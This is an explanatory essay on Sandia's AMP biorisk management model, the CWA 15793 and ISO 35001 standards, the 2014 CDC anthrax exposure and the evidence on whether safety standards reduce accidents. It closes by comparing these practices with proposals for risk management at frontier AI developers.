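# The AMP biorisk management model as a template for risk management at AI developers

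## Biorisk, containment levels and the three parts of the AMP model

Biorisk management means controlling the dangers of keeping and handling disease-causing microbes and toxins in a laboratory, including accidents and theft. The AMP (assessment, mitigation and performance) model is one way to organise and teach this work. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, helped develop it around 2010 and has since taught it to laboratory staff in many countries. AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, also face rare and severe harms, and several proposals recommend that they borrow from biosafety standards or from risk management in general. No known proposal adopts AMP by name, so any comparison has to start from what the model requires of a laboratory.

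### The basic terms

A hazard is a source, situation or act that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tube of live tuberculosis bacteria is always a hazard, but the risk is low while the tube is sealed in a freezer and higher when a technician spins it in a centrifuge, where it can crack and release bacteria into the air. Biorisk is risk from a biological agent or toxin. *Biorisk Assessment* (Cook, 2011), a Sandia course for African biosafety professionals, includes both accidental exposure and deliberate misuse in the term.

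Biosafety means measures against unintentional exposure or accidental release, such as a sealed lid on a centrifuge. Biosecurity means measures against loss, theft, misuse or deliberate release, such as a lock on the freezer and an inventory that would reveal a missing tube. Sandia's trainers reserve the word "threat" for a person who intends harm, because a thief, unlike a cracked tube, can respond to precautions.

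### Biosafety levels and the case against relying on them

Since the early 1980s, US laboratories have matched their precautions to the danger of the work using four biosafety levels (BSLs), which Anthropic later used as a model for its AI Safety Levels. At BSL-1, staff use ordinary hygiene and work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At BSL-2, laboratories restrict entry, and staff do anything likely to spray droplets inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters the air. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them. Staff open cultures only in cabinets, in rooms that draw air inward and sit behind two sets of doors. At BSL-4, the level for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of gas-tight cabinets.

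A parallel scale grades the agents themselves, from risk group 1, agents not associated with disease in healthy adults, to risk group 4, agents likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which no prevention or treatment is usually available. An agent's risk group alone does not determine the biosafety level, and the biosafety level alone does not establish that the work is safe.

Salerno and Gaudioso (2015), in *Laboratory Biorisk Management*, a book they edited as senior managers at Sandia, attacked that habit. Accidents and security lapses had kept happening, including at well-equipped sites in North America and Western Europe, and the publisher's summary concludes that biosafety levels and security regulations alone "may not be sufficient". (The regulations in question govern who may hold and reach a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins, which US law calls select agents.)

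In *Laboratory Biorisk Management*, a talk with the same title as the book, Salerno (2015) explained the reasoning. If the agent determines the precautions, people come to assume that all work with that agent carries the same risk, even though growing tuberculosis bacteria in bulk is far more dangerous than looking at a stained smear of them. Salerno held that many laboratories had come to treat the agent's safety data sheet as the whole risk assessment. Fixed lists also miss organisms that synthetic biology has only just made possible. The biosafety officer typically had responsibility without authority, and separate offices handled safety and security. In an interview for Sandia National Laboratories' *‘Laboratory Biorisk Management’ details safety, security methods for biosciences sites*, Salerno added that facilities had begun sharing risk assessments with one another, which leaves out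 each facility's location, type of work and staff training.

Salerno's talk listed accidents from 2001 to 2009, including anthrax and Ebola incidents at a US Army institute and SARS infections in laboratories in China, Taiwan and Singapore. These accidents show that a high containment level does not guarantee safety. They cannot show that the system was getting worse, because the field was growing fast and the list doesn't include the total amount of laboratory work. Salerno also cited a 2013 survey from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 66% of UK respondents regularly carried out risk assessments and only 25% of US respondents did so formally. Without accident rates, this difference is limited evidence about safety.

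The dispute is also narrower than it looks. In *Rethinking Mitigation Measures*, a chapter written for the book, Boggs, Gaudioso and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that the World Health Organization (WHO) had said in 2004 that the choice of biosafety level should rest on professional judgment and a risk assessment. They also granted that choosing precautions by level is better than having no method. But they wanted laboratories to treat the official guidance as a menu of options and pick from it according to the work at hand. This makes inspection harder, because an inspector can see whether a room has two sets of doors but has to argue with the laboratory about whether its judgment of risk was sound.

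### Assessment

Under the AMP model, a laboratory makes the judgment explicit and then keeps checking it. Sandia's slides join the model's three parts with plus signs, but the instructor's guide to Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to Biorisk Management* (2011) tells trainers not to let students take this for arithmetic, since a laboratory cannot make up for a missing assessment by buying more equipment.

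The trainers' slides for the same course, Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to Biorisk Management* (2011), defined assessment as identifying the hazards, evaluating the risks in light of the controls already in place, and deciding whether those risks are acceptable. Cook used the example of a tiger to teach the evaluation step. A hungry adult tiger loose in an open field scores high on both likelihood and consequence. If the tiger were in a secure enclosure, an attack would be just as bad but much less likely. A playful cub in someone's arms may well scratch them, but it wouldn't do much damage.

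In a laboratory, likelihood depends on things like the routes by which the agent infects people, the dose it takes, and whether the procedure creates an aerosol. Consequence depends on how ill people get, whether a treatment exists, and whether they pass the disease on. Sandia's assessment software, BioRAM, scores the routes of infection separately, so one agent can appear at several points on the same chart. The risk of theft depends instead on how useful the agent would be as a weapon and how easily an insider or outsider could take it. Sandia's trainers planned to tell students that "we assess what we know," because they expected most of them to think of accidents and forget theft.

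A small matrix shows how the ranking works. The numbers here are illustrative, and each cell multiplies likelihood by consequence.

| | Mild illness (1) | Serious but treatable (2) | Often fatal (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely (3)** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Possible (2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Unlikely (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a laboratory accepts any score up to 3. Spinning tuberculosis cultures in an unsealed centrifuge might be "possible" and "serious but treatable", which gives 4, so the laboratory has to act. Using a sealed rotor that staff open only inside a cabinet might lower the likelihood to "unlikely" and the score to 2. Multiplication is only one way to combine likelihood and consequence. Sandia's courses give only R = f(L, C), meaning that risk is some function of the two. In the matrix above, a likely mild illness and an unlikely death both score 3, though many people would not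 consider them equal.

The matrix also doesn't set the threshold for acceptable risk. According to the instructor's guide, that depends on the risk's "owner", who may be cautious or tolerant. The trainers also distinguished the technical assessment from a "concern assessment" of what managers and the public fear, and Cook left students to debate how much weight those fears deserve.

### Mitigation

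Mitigation means the actions and control measures that reduce or remove the risks judged unacceptable during the assessment. Occupational safety specialists rank these measures in a hierarchy of controls, with the generally more effective ones at the top.

Elimination means not doing the dangerous work at all. After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, WHO and its member countries gathered the remaining virus into two laboratories, which removed the risk everywhere else. Substitution means using something less dangerous, such as a weakened strain. Engineering controls are physical safeguards such as cabinets, directed airflow, locks and alarms. Administrative controls are policies, training and decisions about who may do the work, and Sandia lists written practices and procedures as a separate category. Protective equipment such as gloves and respirators comes last because it leaves the hazard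 in place and protects only the wearer. Sandia's trainers compared a car, which has protection built in, with a motorcycle, whose rider has to wear it.

The ranking is a starting point, and Boggs and colleagues gave two warnings about it. The first is that a substitute may not be as safe as it seems. In 2004 staff at the Children's Hospital Oakland Research Institute worked with anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead, and eight people had to take preventive drugs. The second is that some laboratories rely on engineering controls alone. Boggs and colleagues argued that this leads to overdesigned, expensive buildings and a false sense of safety, since a biosafety cabinet protects nobody if its user covers the air intake with equipment. No single measure works perfectly, so laboratories combine several and hope that they do not all fail at once.

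### Performance

Performance is the part of AMP that most distinguishes it from a list of precautions, but its meaning is also the least settled. Sandia's 2011 trainers defined it as running the entire management system, including checks and improvements. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page *Biorisk Management* defines it more narrowly, as continually checking that control measures work and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The narrower definition is more useful because it describes a job that people can fail to do.

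Boggs and colleagues described a biosafety cabinet that illustrates the case for giving performance a separate heading. Someone had installed it without removing the shipping cover from the filter, so it blew air out of the front, towards the worker. Inspectors tested and certified it four times over several years. The laboratory had done its assessment, bought the right control and arranged for it to be checked, but the checks missed the fault.

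Salerno wanted laboratories to choose their safety indicators before an activity starts and monitor them while it runs, because "by evaluating performance you can adjust your safety measures before something happens". Some indicators measure whether people did required tasks, such as testing an autoclave, the pressurised steam oven in which laboratories sterilise waste. Others measure outcomes, such as whether the autoclave killed the microbes.

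Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to Biorisk Management Performance* (2013) illustrates that difference with an invented case. Staff at a tuberculosis laboratory test their autoclave with heat-resistant spores three or four times a year, and in one test out of three the spores survive. Some of the machine's printed records are missing. Internal auditors had noticed the poor storage of records six months earlier, but the technician assigned to fix it moved to another laboratory and nobody followed up. When a waste worker catches tuberculosis and sues, the laboratory cannot prove that it treated the waste, although the worker may well have caught the disease elsewhere. The staff collected the data but failed to act on it, which is why Sandia's trainers drew performance as an arrow leading back to assessment.

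### AMP, Plan-Do-Check-Act and the standards

The AMP loop resembles Plan-Do-Check-Act (PDCA), an improvement cycle familiar from quality management and used in many management systems. A management system is the set of linked policies, roles, procedures and reviews that an organisation uses to set and meet objectives. Sandia National Laboratories' *Biorisk Management Manual Template* presents PDCA as a complement to AMP. Based on their definitions, the steps of the two models correspond roughly as follows.

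| PDCA | AMP | In a tuberculosis laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Assessment, and the choice of controls | List the tasks that could spread bacteria; decide what risk is acceptable |
| Do | Mitigation | Install the sealed rotor; train the staff |
| Check | Performance | Test the cabinet's airflow; review near misses |
| Act | Performance, leading to a new assessment | Change the procedure; assess the changed work |

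AMP matches the Plan-Do-Check-Act (PDCA) cycle only loosely. Sandia National Laboratories' *Summary* (2011), the closing session of a course, puts a complete PDCA cycle inside each part of AMP. A team would plan its assessment, carry it out, check whether it had missed anything and revise it, and then do the same for mitigation and for performance. On this view, PDCA gives the order of steps for each kind of work that AMP names.

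The biorisk management standards, CWA 15793 (a voluntary agreement from 2008) and its successor ISO 35001 (an international standard from 2019), list requirements that an organisation has to meet. Sandia National Laboratories' *Orientation to Biorisk Management* (2012) calls CWA 15793 a "comprehensive framework" and AMP a "simple model". Sandia's 2011 course used the two together by having students sort the failings of a fictional university under the three AMP headings and then look up the paragraphs of the agreement that would address each one. An auditor can check a laboratory against each requirement in the standards, but would have much less to check against with only the three AMP headings.

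AMP is also older than its usual citation. CDC credits the chapter that Lisa Astuto Gribble, Edith Sangalang Tria and Laurie Wallis wrote for Salerno and Gaudioso's 2015 book, but Sandia's trainers were using the name and the three definitions in Sana'a, Yemen, in January 2011. They had adapted that course from a WHO training programme that began in 2010 and that Sandia helped to develop. WHO's *Biorisk Management* (2011) has the same three parts under WHO's own name for the model, so the model was probably developed in that programme. The underlying sequence appeared earlier, in a presentation in Kuala Lumpur (Sandia National Laboratories, 2005) that went from risk assessment through mitigation to monitoring and adjustment.

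### The anthrax exposure at CDC in June 2014

On June 5, 2014, a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory at CDC's Atlanta campus prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax. The extracts were for testing whether mass spectrometry, which can recognise bacteria by their proteins, would identify anthrax faster than existing methods. The scientist treated the bacteria with chemicals and spread samples of the extracts on growth plates to check that nothing had survived. After seeing no growth for 24 hours, the scientist moved the extracts to BSL-2 laboratories, where staff work with fewer protections. On June 13, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of the plates.

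CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported an early count of about 75 staff who needed monitoring and antibiotics. Nobody fell ill. In its report on the incident, CDC (2014) judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax, because the extracts that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the sample on the plate had spent only ten minutes. CDC did not use the AMP headings, so sorting its findings under them is an interpretation, but they fit fairly easily.

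Nobody assessed whether the chemical treatment would kill anthrax spores, which survive conditions that kill ordinary cells. The scientist had taken the treatment from another CDC laboratory, which used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form spores. According to CDC, the overriding factor was the lack of a written study plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. A reviewer who knew the literature would have had a good chance of catching the mistake, since a 2012 paper had found that this method did not sterilise anthrax. The reviewer might also have questioned the use of a virulent strain. The supervisor had asked for one in case harmless strains gave different readings, but according to the manufacturer the instrument cannot distinguish strains of one species. The scientist could have used a harmless strain with little effect on the experiment. This is substitution, which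 is near the top of the hierarchy of controls.

The chemical treatment was the control that nobody had validated. When CDC tested it afterwards, it killed all the ordinary cells, but a handful of the 50,000 spores survived 24 hours in the chemicals and produced four colonies. A very fine filter removes spores, and the scientist filtered half of each extract, but only to see whether filtering would alter the readings. The plate that grew anthrax came from an unfiltered half.

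Clean plates after 24 hours gave false assurance that the extract was safe. The laboratory that supplied the method waited 48 hours, but a misunderstanding over the telephone led to the shorter wait. CDC doubted that another 24 hours would have made the difference, because the treatment had damaged the surviving cells or spores, and traces of the chemicals on the plate may have held back their growth. Nobody had shown that a clean plate at either time meant the extract was safe. The problem came to light by luck, because the scientist had meant to sterilise and discard the plates after the first day, but had trouble opening the autoclave door and put them back in the incubator for another week.

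The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out vials of anthrax DNA that its staff believed to be free of live bacteria, and the recipients found live anthrax in them. The laboratory responded with new quality checks and a signature rule, but only for DNA preparations. The 2014 extracts contained protein, and no written procedure covered them. In AMP's terms, performance did feed back into assessment after 2006, but the people revising the rules tried to prevent that particular accident without considering other ways live pathogens might leave the laboratory.

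Salerno said that the events of that year "demonstrate exactly what we've argued". They do support the claim that containment levels aren't enough. The laboratory had BSL-3 rooms and a cabinet, and the scientist had BSL-3 training, but none of this helped once someone carried the extracts out of the laboratory. A single case, sorted into the model's three parts after the fact, is weaker evidence that AMP would have prevented the incident. A defender of the older system could reply that the laboratory needed to enforce ordinary rules. CDC's halt on biological material leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories fits that reading, as does its requirement for written, validated procedures for killing an agent before it leaves containment. Other remedies look much more like a management system, including a single official accountable for laboratory safety across the agency and regular reviews of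 research under way.

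## What CWA 15793 and ISO 35001 require, and what is known about their effect

Some remedies CDC adopted after the anthrax incident resemble duties that CWA 15793 set out in 2008. The agreement and its successor, ISO 35001, specify who is responsible for biorisk management, what records they keep and who checks on them.

### From workshop agreement to international standard

A CWA, or CEN Workshop Agreement, is a voluntary text that interested parties write by consensus in a workshop of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Participants can come from anywhere in the world, and they fund the work and decide what goes into the text. CEN's members, which are national standards bodies, endorse the procedure but take no responsibility for the content. According to its cover, CWA 15793 "can in no way be held as being an official standard".

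Seventy-six people from 24 countries took part in developing CWA 15793, along with WHO, and another 33 stakeholders sent comments. An expert involved in the process told Hadshar (2023), in *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity*, that the group had started in Europe because the procedure there was easier. Hadshar calls the result an EU standard, which overstates its status. In 2011 the participants renewed the agreement for three years without any technical change, but they replaced the word "standard" with "CWA" or "Agreement" throughout at the request of CEN's national members.

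Laboratories soon wanted help interpreting the text. *Development of a tool to perform systematic gap analysis of Biosafety program* (Rengarajan, 2010) reports that 55 people from 19 countries met to write guidance. CEN published the guidance in 2012 as CWA 16393. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 35001 in November 2019. CDC's *ISO 35001 Standard Published* names Salerno, the critic of biosafety levels, as its lead author.

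CWA 16393 has since expired. In its description of a project to replace it, ISO wrote that guidance was "seriously needed". The replacement, ISO/TS 7446, *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations*, came out in January 2026, more than six years after ISO 35001, the standard it explains. It is 139 pages long, with seven annexes, and adds no requirements.

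### What the 2011 agreement requires

Each clause of CWA 15793 has its requirement in a box, and most have advisory notes underneath. The drafters expected laboratories to consider every recommendation in the notes, but stated that none is a requirement. Some of the provisions that sound strongest are only in the notes, so they are not requirements.

The agreement gives top management, meaning the chief executive and directors, ultimate responsibility for the system. They must sign a policy that puts biorisk management ahead of every operational requirement other than health and safety. Under such a policy, a director could not skip a risk assessment to meet a grant deadline. A named senior manager oversees the system and reports to top management on how well it is working.

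The laboratory also needs a biorisk management adviser, often called a biosafety officer. The adviser must be independent of the people running the research, report directly to the responsible senior manager, and have the authority to stop work they judge unsafe. These rules address Salerno's complaint that biosafety officers had responsibility without authority. Under the notes, ordinary workers should also be able to stop unsafe work, and managers should protect staff who report problems.

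People who have this authority on paper may not use it. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) reports on a meeting of US biosafety professionals, who said that raising concerns could damage their relationships at work or reduce their influence. Some people in that position soften a warning, delay it or keep quiet. The participants had an interest in arguing for more authority, but the problem they describe is plausible for any adviser whose employer also wants the research done.

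A biorisk management committee acts as an independent review group. It must have written terms of reference, a suitable range of expertise and a senior chair, and it must track the actions it assigns until they are complete. Its power to approve new work appears only in the notes, not in the requirements. The table shows what the requirements and the notes each cover on other subjects.

| Subject | What the laboratory has to do | What only the notes recommend |
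|---|---|---|
| New work | Set criteria for work that needs prior approval; make scientific managers responsible for ensuring that risk assessments are complete and approved | Have the committee approve proposals |
| Changes | Put changes to the facility's design, operation and maintenance through a documented process | Evaluate the effect on risk and approve the change before making it |
| Killing agents | Choose appropriate decontamination methods and apply them effectively | Hold data showing that the method works under the laboratory's own conditions |
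| Inventory | Keep an accurate list of agents and toxins, control transfers, review the list at set intervals and minimise quantities | Investigate agents that may be missing |
| Incidents | Have written procedures to record, analyse and learn from them | Look for root causes and trends, and track the follow-up |
| Audits | Inspect and audit at planned intervals, and verify that managers have fixed the faults | Add random, unannounced inspections |
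| Management review | Have top management review the whole system at planned intervals | Do this at least once a year |

The row on killing agents bears most directly on the 2014 anthrax incident, in which nobody had shown that the chemical treatment killed spores. The agreement's statement of scope makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that their procedures are "appropriate and validated", so it would be hard to defend using a method without proof that it works. But the boxes, read alone, could be taken to require only an appropriate method, so an auditor would have to argue that proof is also required.

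The agreement defines an incident as any event with the potential to cause harm, so near misses count. It separately covers nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. For example, if an autoclave's printed records are missing, the laboratory has to record the fault, remove its cause and verify that the remedy worked. Nobody did that verification in Sandia's fictional tuberculosis laboratory. The agreement also requires preventive action against faults that have not yet happened. CDC's narrow response to its 2006 anthrax shipment would have looked weak against that requirement.

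The requirements don't use containment levels or risk groups, although the drafters considered both fully compatible with the agreement. A laboratory can keep its BSL-3 rooms and run the management system around them. The agreement also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each organisation chooses its own assessment method and decides how much risk to accept, so two laboratories could both conform while accepting quite different risks. Audits won't necessarily correct this, because the auditor can be an employee, as long as they aren't responsible for the work being audited, and certification by an outside body is optional.

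That much discretion is hard to inspect. One expert Hadshar interviewed said US inspectors fall back on lists even where the official guidance is risk-based, because the inspection workforce is not sophisticated enough for the more consultative approach of the UK or Canada.

Conforming also takes a lot of work. Rengarajan turned CWA 15793 and its guidance into a checklist of 391 questions for finding gaps in a laboratory's existing programme, including 245 on implementation and operation, 71 on checking and corrective action, and 12 on management review. Rengarajan had not yet tested the checklist, so it is little evidence of how laboratories would score, but its length gives an idea of the burden. The drafters recognised that small organisations might find the agreement harder to meet because they have limited staff and money, and advised them to work out how each clause could apply to them.

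### What ISO 35001 kept and changed

ISO 35001 is also voluntary, and it keeps the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. The contents of ISO's 2026 guide show that the standard keeps the main roles too, including top management, the committee and the adviser.

The most visible change is that the biorisk standard now follows ISO's common structure for management system standards, with seven main clauses on the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO 45001, the workplace health and safety standard, has the same basic structure, so an organisation that already uses one can build on it when adopting the other. Morris (2024), in *Worth the risk?*, an article about New Zealand laboratories, cautions that a certificate for another ISO standard does not guarantee that a laboratory meets the requirements of the biorisk standard.

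The clause on context is largely new. It requires an organisation to examine its circumstances and what outside parties expect of it before designing the system. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of certification systems, the planning clause requires laboratories to consider external factors such as emerging pathogens and new regulations when they update their risk assessments. The planning chapter of ISO's guide covers hazard and threat identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and performance evaluation, in that order. This follows the AMP sequence, as would be expected given who led the drafting.

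Clause 9 covers checking. As Morris describes it, internal auditors have to compare the system with the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's. Management reviews have to cover whether the system is meeting its objectives and what has changed inside and outside the organisation. ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) applies to any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials, but it excludes laboratories that test food or animal feed for microbes, and the risks of growing genetically modified crops.

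### How many laboratories use the standard

Nobody appears to have published a count of laboratories certified to ISO 35001. An expert who helped set up the standard told Hadshar in 2023 that it was not clear there was much adoption. A year later Morris reported that few high-containment laboratories anywhere had sought certification, and none in New Zealand. Morris also reported, citing a personal communication from May 2024, that Indonesia was the only country that had put ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards. This may have changed since. *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* describes an attempt to bring diagnostic laboratories up to the standard, and notes that few others are working towards it.

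Some of the barriers are practical. A laboratory may need to invest heavily in its buildings and equipment, and its leaders have to stay committed. The standard also costs money to read, although its supporters want every laboratory to follow it. In January 2024, CDC announced in *Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations* (2024) that it could offer laboratories access to the text, which may help.

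Another barrier is that most countries have no national body to certify laboratories. Morris discusses a proposal from the Global BioLabs project, which tracks high-containment laboratories, to have an existing international group of biosafety regulators do the audits. National regulators could do them instead, but other countries might not trust their certificates. Some Australian laboratories have adopted parts of the standard without seeking a certificate, so even an accurate count of certificates would understate its influence.

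Voluntary rules in biology have sometimes been followed much more widely than ISO 35001. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). They bound only researchers with NIH funding, but Paul Berg, one of the scientists behind the guidelines, believed that private companies followed them more closely than most universities did. The companies had more money to spend on safety and feared that local communities would shut them down. Hadshar was only 60% confident in the general claim that voluntary compliance is sometimes higher than mandatory compliance. If Berg was right, though, the low uptake of ISO 35001 is probably due more to weak incentives than to the standard being voluntary.

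Laboratories that researchers have measured against the standard tend to fall short in the same areas. *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory* (Bowolaksono, Lestari and colleagues, 2021) checked 11 university laboratories against 202 items and found that none had set up a biorisk management system. Morris notes that performance evaluation consistently scored lowest, mainly because most of the laboratories had not carried out internal audits. *Implementation of Bio-Risk Management System in a National Clinical and Medical Referral* found that most laboratories at a national medical referral centre met the requirements, but with limitations in leadership support, documentation and evaluation.

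### Whether the standards reduce accidents

Laboratories that conform to a standard do not necessarily have fewer accidents, and no known study compares accident rates in laboratories before and after they adopted CWA 15793 or ISO 35001. Hadshar was 90% confident that the evidence base for biosafety and biosecurity standards in general is poor. One expert said that much of the field was "flying ~blind" because it lacked outcome data, such as the number of incidents per laboratory per year. Hadshar's report took about 40 hours and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so its individual claims need some caution. The claim that outcome data are lacking is easier to accept than most, because anyone could refute it by producing the data.

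The standards do little to fill the gap. CWA 15793 requires a laboratory to record and analyse its incidents, but not to publish the records or pool them with other laboratories' data. The expert Hadshar quoted wanted the field to agree on reporting standards before introducing new rules, so that people could tell whether a rule had made any difference.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a policy paper, recommends that all high-risk laboratories adopt systems aligned with ISO 35001, with dedicated funding and external audits. It cites evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic that laboratories with structured systems for assessing risk and reporting incidents were better at identifying and responding to new threats. That is a benefit if the finding holds up, but it doesn't show that fewer people caught infections at work or that fewer pathogens escaped.

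### Evidence from workplace safety

The best indirect evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. CWA 15793 took many of its definitions from OHSAS 18001, including those of risk assessment, audit, nonconformity and corrective action. Unlike the biorisk standards, OHSAS 18001 has a large number of certified workplaces and official statistics on injuries.

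In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI, a certification body, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than similar ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about as likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced total injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

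This design is fairly strong for a question that is hard to settle by experiment. It can still mislead if something else changed at the same time as certification. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both seek the certificate and fix the machines, and any benefit from the fixes would then be credited to the certificate.

A larger study from Spain, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), is less encouraging. It used interviews with managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. The rates below are accidents per 1,000 employees.

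| Type of accident | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this simple comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms did worse. After adjusting for sector and size, the researchers found a small link between certification and fewer minor accidents. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents and under 1% of the variation in serious ones. Sectors with more minor and serious accidents also had more certified firms, and the researchers suspected that some firms wanted the certificate mainly for their image.

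The Spanish study does not establish that certification causes deaths, because it compared firms at one time rather than following them before and after certification. Firms in dangerous industries may also have had more reason to seek a certificate. Mining and manufacturing was the only sector with a significant difference in deaths, and since deaths are rare, a few bad accidents could have produced much of it. The US study is stronger evidence on the effect of certification because it tracked changes over time. The Spanish study is still a reason not to assume that a standard associated with fewer minor injuries will also reduce the worst accidents.

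There are good reasons to expect injury rates to be a poor guide to the risk of a serious laboratory accident. Most workplace injuries come from common dangers, such as falls and badly guarded machines, and a company can reduce them a lot without making a disaster less likely. Injury statistics also count only harm to workers, while the worst laboratory accidents harm people or animals outside. Morris gives the example of the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in southern England, which investigators traced to broken pipes at the Pirbright research site. The virus infected livestock on eight farms, but a count of staff injuries at Pirbright would not have included the outbreak. The anthrax incident at CDC would not have appeared in an injury count either, since nobody fell ill.

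In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, however, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety performance at 211 US manufacturers improved after certification. The gains were larger in operations that were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Small errors can grow into large accidents in such operations, so a management system may help most where the danger is greatest. But better safety performance at manufacturers does not show that certification reduces catastrophes.

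Measuring such a fall directly would be very difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious escape happens on average once in every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. Over ten years, 300 laboratories would have about three escapes in total. If certification reduced the risk by 20%, the expected number would be 2.4, and chance alone would often produce a bigger difference.

Near misses are more common and would give researchers more data, but Gillum and Vogel found that reporting systems often fail to capture them. A laboratory that adopts a management system may also record more near misses because its staff have started looking for them, so its record could appear to get worse even as its safety improved.

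## Proposals to manage AI developers' risks in the same way

Many AI developers already publish a frontier safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Several critics want developers to borrow from older fields. A few have looked to biosafety, but the more detailed proposals come from general risk management.

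### Lessons from the US biosafety manual

The proposal that borrows most directly from biosafety is *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023), a forum post that goes through the US government's biosafety manual and notes what each principle might mean for AI. Some ideas carry over easily. The manual summarizes known biological agents, and stepanlos suggested similar summaries for AI models, with each model's risks and intended uses. Rules against leaks also have a counterpart in AI, where a well-meaning employee might send part of a dangerous model through an unencrypted messaging service.

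Other ideas are harder to apply to AI. Laboratories grade an agent partly by how infectious and transmissible it is, and stepanlos tentatively suggested a model's ability to copy itself as the equivalent. The manual also advises laboratories to err on the side of caution when they know little about an agent. This can mean better suits and more ventilation, but stepanlos was unsure what it would mean for an unfamiliar AI model.

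In the post, stepanlos thought AI guidelines might have to be legally binding because staff at an AI developer have less personal incentive to follow them. Laboratory workers who ignore the rules may catch the disease themselves, while AI staff face less immediate danger from a model.

Although stepanlos disclaimed any expertise in biosafety and didn't discuss AMP, the manual's six steps overlap with it. A laboratory identifies the hazards of the agent and then those of the procedure, chooses a biosafety level, consults an outside expert, checks that staff are proficient, and keeps reviewing its safeguards. The post gives much less detail on who must take these steps and who can overrule them, which is most of what CWA 15793 specifies.

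GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends that people show biosafety certification before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, and it proposes a registry of incidents and near misses involving AI in biology. Unlike the AMP idea, these measures address what users might do with a model in biology and would not change how a developer runs its own training.

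### Lessons from general risk management

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) drew on risk management in aviation and nuclear power for *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They objected that developers' frameworks mostly ignored the existing literature on risk management, and that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would accept. Their own framework has four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

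In the central step, the developer translates the level of risk it accepts into measurable indicators. It first sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, such as how often its safeguards succeed. Once the model's score passes a threshold, the safeguards must meet a corresponding threshold.

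For example, suppose a developer tolerates a 1% annual chance of a certain attack, and experts estimate that the chance would be 5% if the developer released, without safeguards, a model that scores above 60% on the test. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 80% of the attacks, because 5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%. If the next model would raise the chance to 10%, they have to prevent at least 90%. According to Campos and colleagues, developers in practice have few mitigations for the worst risks, so the main thing they can vary is the capability of the models they build.

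Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance for AI, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The FAA's limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until regulators do this for AI, developers would set and document their own limit. The estimates are the weak point, because a developer would often have to ask experts how much a model with a given test score raises the chance of an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

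Performance is a separate part of AMP, while Campos and colleagues put monitoring under treatment. The difference may be mostly in the labels, since they also want independent auditors, a named owner for each risk, and a board that oversees how senior managers handle risk. AMP's three headings assign none of those roles, and laboratories have to get them from the standards.

People also disagree about which fields to copy. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that nuclear power is a poor model because its technology changes slowly. It argued that finance, cybersecurity, enterprise risk management and environmental risk assessment are better models because AI risk changes fast, often involves an adversary, takes many forms and falls on society as a whole. The commentary did not consider biorisk management, which shares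 at least two of these features because it deals with thieves as well as accidents, and with harm outside the laboratory.

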